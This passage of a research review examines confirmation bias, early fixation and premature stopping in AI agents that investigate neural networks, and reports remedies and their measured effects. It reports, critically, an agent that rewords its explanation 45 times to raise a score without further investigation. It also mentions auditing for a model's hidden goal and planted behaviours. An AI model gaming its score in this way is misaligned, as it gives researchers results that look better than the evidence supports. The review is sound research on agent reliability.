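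Jaffe and Sherburn also found signs of uncritical testing in a strong model, Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It could so mistake a lucky result for a real improvement, much as the biologists could when they moved on after a welcome result. In the best human attempts, people first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. The observation about Fable 5.1 comes from reading transcripts, and Jaffe and Sherburn do not report how often this happened or whether Opus 5.5 did the same.

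The experts also cancelled more experiments partway through, about 11% of those they proposed in their best attempts, compared with 7% for Opus 5.5 and 3% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 usually cancelled only because of a bug. This could mean that it was slower to give up on an idea, but it also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while people usually made a single change, so cancelling would have lost more work.

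Newer models seem less prone to fixating early on one solution. Older ones such as o1 often found one workable solution and spent the rest of the budget adjusting its settings. After 30 hours of computing, 21% of GPT-5's attempts were still improving, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's. The difference could come from better ideas or from a greater willingness to abandon old ones.

TasteVal provides no evidence on premature stopping, because its rules required every participant to use the whole budget. It also gave participants a reliable score after each submission, which would expose many wrong ideas even if participants did not try to refute them.

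Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much that score helped by withholding it on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the best experts, who could still see their scores, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts might have lost as much without their scores. But an agent that studies a neuron in an ordinary trained network never has a score that measures how close its explanation is to the truth.

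## What reduces the bias and the early stopping?

Several remedies have improved agents' results, but researchers tested many of them on puzzles, simulated worlds or materials science. The studies on neural networks found better answers or predictions, but did not measure how often bias or early stopping occurred with and without the remedy.

| Remedy | Failing it addresses | What researchers tried it on |
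|---|---|---|
| Instructions to test opposites or find two rules | One-sided tests | Number and machine puzzles |
| Fine-tuning on such tests | One-sided tests | The same puzzles, and mathematics problems |
| Training that rewards exploration | Early fixation, narrow search | Text-based worlds |
| A reader who does not know the hypothesis | Biased reading of results | Neurons in image networks |
| A test that the agent must pass before finishing | Premature stopping | Image classifiers and detectors |
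| Many runs in parallel | Early fixation | A language model with a hidden goal |
| Written records of belief | Disregarded counterexamples | Materials science |
| Prompt edits with measured outcomes | Biased reading of results | Whole language models |

### Instructions from psychology

In April 2026, Jhaveri and colleagues tried two sets of instructions that psychologists had developed for people playing Wason's number game. In one set, called Dual-Goal, the model has to find and state two rules, one for triples that fit the hidden rule (DAX) and one for all other triples (MED). The feedback after each test is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", so a triple that doesn't fit the hidden rule is still an example of one of the rules the model is looking for.

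In Think-in-Opposites, the model picks one feature of an example and tests a triple with the opposite feature. If the example is 12, −36, −36, the feature might be that the last two numbers are equal, and the model could test 2, 4, 6, where they differ. If the new triple still fits the hidden rule, that feature probably doesn't matter.

| Average | Ordinary instructions | Dual-Goal | Think-in-Opposites |
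|---|---|---|---|
| Success, six models with reasoning | 42% | 57% | 55% |
| Success, five models without reasoning | 19% | 13% | 25% |
| Tokens per turn, five models with reasoning | 1,200 | 1,660 | 1,410 |

Jhaveri and colleagues report an overall improvement from 42% to 56%, but this figure averages the two remedies and covers only the models with reasoning. Without reasoning, Dual-Goal cut Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 10%. Part of this drop came before the first test, because the share of rules the model guessed from the starting triple alone fell from 23% to 10%. It then found no further rules in 45 tests. Its I:C ratio hardly changed (0.50 to 0.46), so more one-sided testing does not explain the drop. Stating two rules at once, with no room to reason, may have been too hard for the model.

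Dual-Goal also had uneven effects on the models with reasoning. Their average success rose from 14% to 72% on rules about signs, such as "all positive", but fell from 65% to 57% on rules about number properties. The number-property rules include the three narrowest rules, for which discouraging positive tests may do harm. Think-in-Opposites raised average success in all four rule categories.

The improvement may not come entirely from less one-sided testing. Think-in-Opposites raised QwQ-32B's success from 50% to 59% while its ratio barely changed (0.36 to 0.37), though a difference of seven episodes in 80 could be due to chance.

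Jhaveri and colleagues did not test these instructions on an agent that studies networks. Think-in-Opposites would suit the imagined stripe neuron, because the opposite of "stripes on an animal" is stripes on an object, such as the striped shirt. But a picture has far more features than three numbers do, and the agent would have to choose the right one to reverse.

### Training a model to test differently

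Instructions lengthen every prompt, and someone may have to rewrite them for each new task. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore also trained models to test opposites without being told to. They collected 72,000 tests that a model had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, paired them with the ordinary instructions, and trained a model to reproduce the tests and the reasoning behind them. For comparison, they trained Qwen3-8B on tests that the larger Qwen3-32B had proposed under the ordinary instructions. All these models used reasoning.

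| Model trained | Source of the tests | Number rules solved | Machine puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Itself, testing opposites | 21% → 35% | 32% → 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, ordinary instructions | 21% → 44% | 32% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B, testing opposites | 21% → 59% | 32% → 38% |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, testing opposites | 41% → 64% | 57% → 77% |

Qwen3-8B gained 23 points by copying the larger model's ordinary tests and 38 points by copying its tests of opposites. So more than half of the 38-point gain could come from imitating a stronger model.

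The last column shows how far the training carried over to the Blicket test, the puzzle about which objects switch on a machine, which no model had trained on. Only Qwen3-32B's improvement is too large to be chance, and its ratio also rose, from 0.54 to 0.88. The untrained Qwen3-32B did better than the trained one, at 86%, when its prompt told it to test opposites.

After training on its own tests, Qwen3-8B also became better at correcting mistakes in competition mathematics. With up to five retries, each after being told its answer was wrong, it solved 60% of the AIME 2025 problems, up from 33%. Qwen3-32B's improvement was too small to rule out chance. An interpretability agent is rarely told that its answer is wrong, so this skill would help it only after something else had exposed the error.

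Each training run took two to four days on one or two high-end chips. On GSM8K, a set of easier mathematics problems, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

Ye and colleagues rewarded exploration directly to counter the narrowing they had seen when they rewarded only finished tasks. In May 2026, they trained models on five task attempts for every run of free exploration. The reward for exploring was coverage, the share of important things the agent discovered.

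| Average task success | Trained on tasks only | Trained on tasks and exploration | The same, with time to explore before each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4% | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The gains are small, but the rate of repeated actions in failed runs fell from 63% to 25%, and the rate of recovery from errors in those runs rose from 0% to 20%.

A second agent did worse with notes from only ten steps of exploration than with no notes at all. A single underwater picture misled MAIA in a similar way.

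This training would be hard to copy for neurons because the reward requires a complete list of things to discover, which researchers could write for a synthetic neuron but not for a natural one. Rewarding variety alone would also give an agent credit for testing the hypothesis "trains" on an apple and a cathedral, even though those tests cannot refute it.

### A reader who does not know the hypothesis

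An agent can run a good test and still interpret the result in favour of its hypothesis. To limit this, Rott Shaham and colleagues let MAIA consult a new instance of GPT-4V that has no record of the earlier experiments. The new instance describes the highlighted part of a picture or summarises what several pictures have in common.

Suppose MAIA's hypothesis is "zebras" and a zebra-patterned sofa produces a high activation. MAIA might count the sofa as related to zebras, whereas a reader that has never seen the hypothesis is more likely to mention black and white stripes.

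The second reader does not choose which pictures MAIA tests. If MAIA draws only zebras, an unbiased reader will correctly report that they are all zebras, which will not help MAIA reach the hypothesis "stripes". The reader is also a copy of the model that runs MAIA, so the two may misread a picture in the same way.

MAIA selects when to request a description. Rott Shaham and colleagues observed that it did so when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the pictures were complex. An agent with a simple wrong hypothesis and no failures so far may therefore never request one. Requiring a description after each experiment would prevent this, but would add a model call each time.

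Rott Shaham and colleagues concluded in 2024 that, even with this tool, MAIA needed human steering to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from small samples.

### A test before the agent may finish

Li and colleagues addressed premature stopping more directly with SAIA, an October 2025 agent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA looks for attributes that an image classifier relies on, such as a classroom setting when it recognises teachers. Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes prompts for 20 pictures of the object that the classifier recognises. Ten include the suspected attribute and should score high, while the other ten omit it and should score low. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA reopens the inquiry.

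SAIA then receives the 20 results and ten high-scoring photographs. Its instructions attribute the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist" and tell it to group all the high-scoring pictures from both sets together. People look for evidence against a hypothesis more readily when it is someone else's, so the wording may help, but Li and colleagues did not test its effect separately.

One test on the 130 classifiers with planted dependencies measured how often SAIA's conclusion correctly predicted whether a new picture would score high or low. The results by round are published only as curves, without the underlying numbers. Average accuracy rose over the rounds and approached the accuracy achieved with the true description. It levelled off early when the planted dependency was strong, but with weaker dependencies it fluctuated at first and SAIA needed more rounds.

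This measure closely resembles the test that SAIA has to pass before it finishes, so accuracy might rise partly because SAIA keeps trying until it passes. Li and colleagues also ran an agent like MAIA ten independent times and kept the best of the ten conclusions by the same measure. SAIA still did better, so repeated attempts alone do not explain its advantage.

SAIA's advantage is modest by a more independent measure, in which GPT-4 compared each description with the planted answer. For strong dependencies, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's description to those of the other methods 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

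Another ten classifiers depended on two attributes. Five required both, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and SAIA found both attributes for four of them. The other five responded to either attribute, and SAIA found both for only one. The agent without self-testing never found both.

Klayman and Ha's analysis predicts this difference. If the classifier requires both wood and a beach, "wooden benches" is too broad, and the error will show up when wooden benches in a park score low. If either attribute is enough, "wooden benches" is too narrow. The ten wooden benches will score high and the ten metal ones will score low unless one happens to be on a beach, so SAIA will probably confirm its hypothesis and stop.

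Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA struggled with these classifiers because it stopped after finding one attribute. This can explain only one of the four failures, because in the other three SAIA found neither attribute. For the bench classifier, one of those three, it settled on "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings".

The self-test also depends on the image generator. When Li and colleagues replaced half of SAIA's image requests with blank ones, SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials. When the generator mostly drew men, SAIA needed more rounds to study a tie detector that relied on the presence of a man, probably because it had few pictures without a man for comparison.

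When Li and colleagues checked SAIA's explanations of ordinary trained models on real photographs, some predicted the models' scores better than others. SAIA found that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Generated pictures with crosswalks scored 0.54 on average and those without them 0.33, and the gap was wider on real photographs, at 0.49 against 0.07. For SAIA's explanation of how the image model CLIP recognizes wine glasses, the average scores with and without the attribute were 0.27 and 0.21 on generated pictures, but 0.21 and 0.20 on photographs. A self-test that included real photographs would have shown how little the wine-glass explanation predicts.

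A full run of ten rounds costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes.

Better tests do not help an agent much if it is working towards a score that rewards something else. Parkhamchuk and Payne had a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent explain features of the language model Gemma-2-2B. They gave it tools for positive and negative tests, for matched pairs that differ in one element, and for inputs designed to break its hypothesis. On 27 features, its explanations scored 81.6%, compared with 83.8% for Delphi, which has a language model write a description from a fixed set of activating texts.

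In one run, the agent tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded its explanation 45 times to try to get a 2% higher score, without investigating further. The scoring may also have hidden real improvements. Explanations by human experts averaged only 67.6%, although they had taken more care over unusual cases. For one feature, "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on one measure, while a human explanation that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%.

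Parkhamchuk and Payne found that showing the agent examples from the whole range of activations kept it from fixating on patterns that appear only in the examples with the highest activations. Their agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature.

### Many runs in parallel

An agent that fixates on a wrong idea in one run may start with a better one in another. In July 2025, Anthropic raised its auditing agent's success rate from 13% to 42% by having an outer agent combine the findings of many parallel runs.

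Repeating the same audit would raise the success rate even if no run learned anything from another. If each run succeeds 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.87ᵏ

| Runs | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 20 | 94% |

Four runs would therefore be enough to reach 42% if the outer agent always recognised the right answer. Pooling would have added something beyond the effect of repetition only if Anthropic used fewer than four runs, and Anthropic says it used "many". If it used ten, about 75% of the pools would have contained a correct run, and the outer agent would have failed to choose the right answer in almost half of those.

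The formula is a reasonable guide here because all the runs investigated the same target from the same starting point. Repetition helps less when targets vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds 26% of the time on half of the targets and never on the rest. Its average success rate is still 13%, but with four runs per target, at least one run would succeed on only 35% of targets, and no number of runs could raise that above 50%.

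The cost grows with the number of runs, and someone has to judge the results. Anthropic's separate red-teaming agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a target in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

### Written records of belief

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, from July 2026, presents the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which is meant to stop agents from overlooking contrary results. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and a reason for it. It can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence that it certifies as trustworthy. The software lets the agent call a hypothesis "supported" only at 0.8 or above and "refuted" only at 0.2 or below. If the agent can't test a hypothesis further, it marks the hypothesis "dormant" and gives a reason.

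A reader can then check each change in the agent's probabilities. In one run, the agent lowered the probability of a hypothesis from 0.35 to 0.16. By Bayes' rule, this is right only if the evidence was about 2.8 times as likely when the hypothesis was false as when it was true, and the reader can judge whether it was.

The protocol also discourages early stopping. The software keeps prompting the agent to continue and ends the run only after the agent takes no action in response to three prompts in a row. This resembles the rule of stopping only when no serious rival hypothesis remains, except that the agent can set a rival aside as dormant without refuting it.

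The agent, running on GPT-5.5, had to explain which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces favors, so it studied the model's predictions and not its internal parts. In three runs with the protocol, the agent went through the full cycle of hypothesis, test, evidence and changed belief. In three runs without the protocol, an agent that only made and revised plans spent 83% of the counted steps on tests and never stated a change of belief. This is weak evidence that the protocol improves reasoning, because only the agent using it was required to record its beliefs.

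Some results suggest that the protocol leaves confirmation bias in place. Across three research questions, every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended as supported. The agent may have reserved high probabilities for ideas that deserved them, or it may not have tested those ideas hard enough. Hypotheses the agent made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, which already meets the threshold for "supported". The agent also sets every probability and judges its own evidence, so its records can look orderly even when its judgement is biased.

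Weaker models made less use of the protocol. GPT-5.5 proposed 14.7 hypotheses per run on average and settled them all, while GPT-5.4-mini proposed 6.7 and left 36% open. In one of three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached the results to any of the hypotheses.

### Edits with measured outcomes

An agent has less freedom to interpret a result in its own favour when the result is a count. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that explains unexpected behaviour in language models by editing their prompts. It first collects 30 responses to a prompt, and a model flags anything odd. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how much the frequency of the behaviour changes. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support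 the agent's explanation.

In one case, the language model Gemma made a coding error, and the agent proposed that the parameter names "min" and "max" had misled Gemma. This explanation predicts that renaming the parameters would prevent the error. If the error had continued at the same rate after the renaming, the agent could hardly have argued that the result supported its explanation.

The agent still chooses the edits, so it can leave out the one that would refute its hypothesis. The separate judge can object that the experiments are too few or one-sided, but it may also overlook the missing edit. Karvonen and colleagues accept that many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, and treat only the measured outcomes as ground truth. They did not compare CHIVE with an agent that lacked these safeguards, so its effect on bias is unknown.

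Measuring also takes many responses. If a behaviour occurs about half the time and the agent compares 30 responses with 30 others, a difference of less than about 25 percentage points could easily be due to chance. An investigation that uses 30 responses per experiment needs 150 to 450 responses in addition to the original 30.

Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour, and it did no better with any of three tools for reading activations than with the transcript alone. The tools usually revealed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never whether one caused the other. For the coding error, one tool showed that Gemma was probably generating a number between "min" and "max", but only renaming the parameters could test whether their names caused the mistake.
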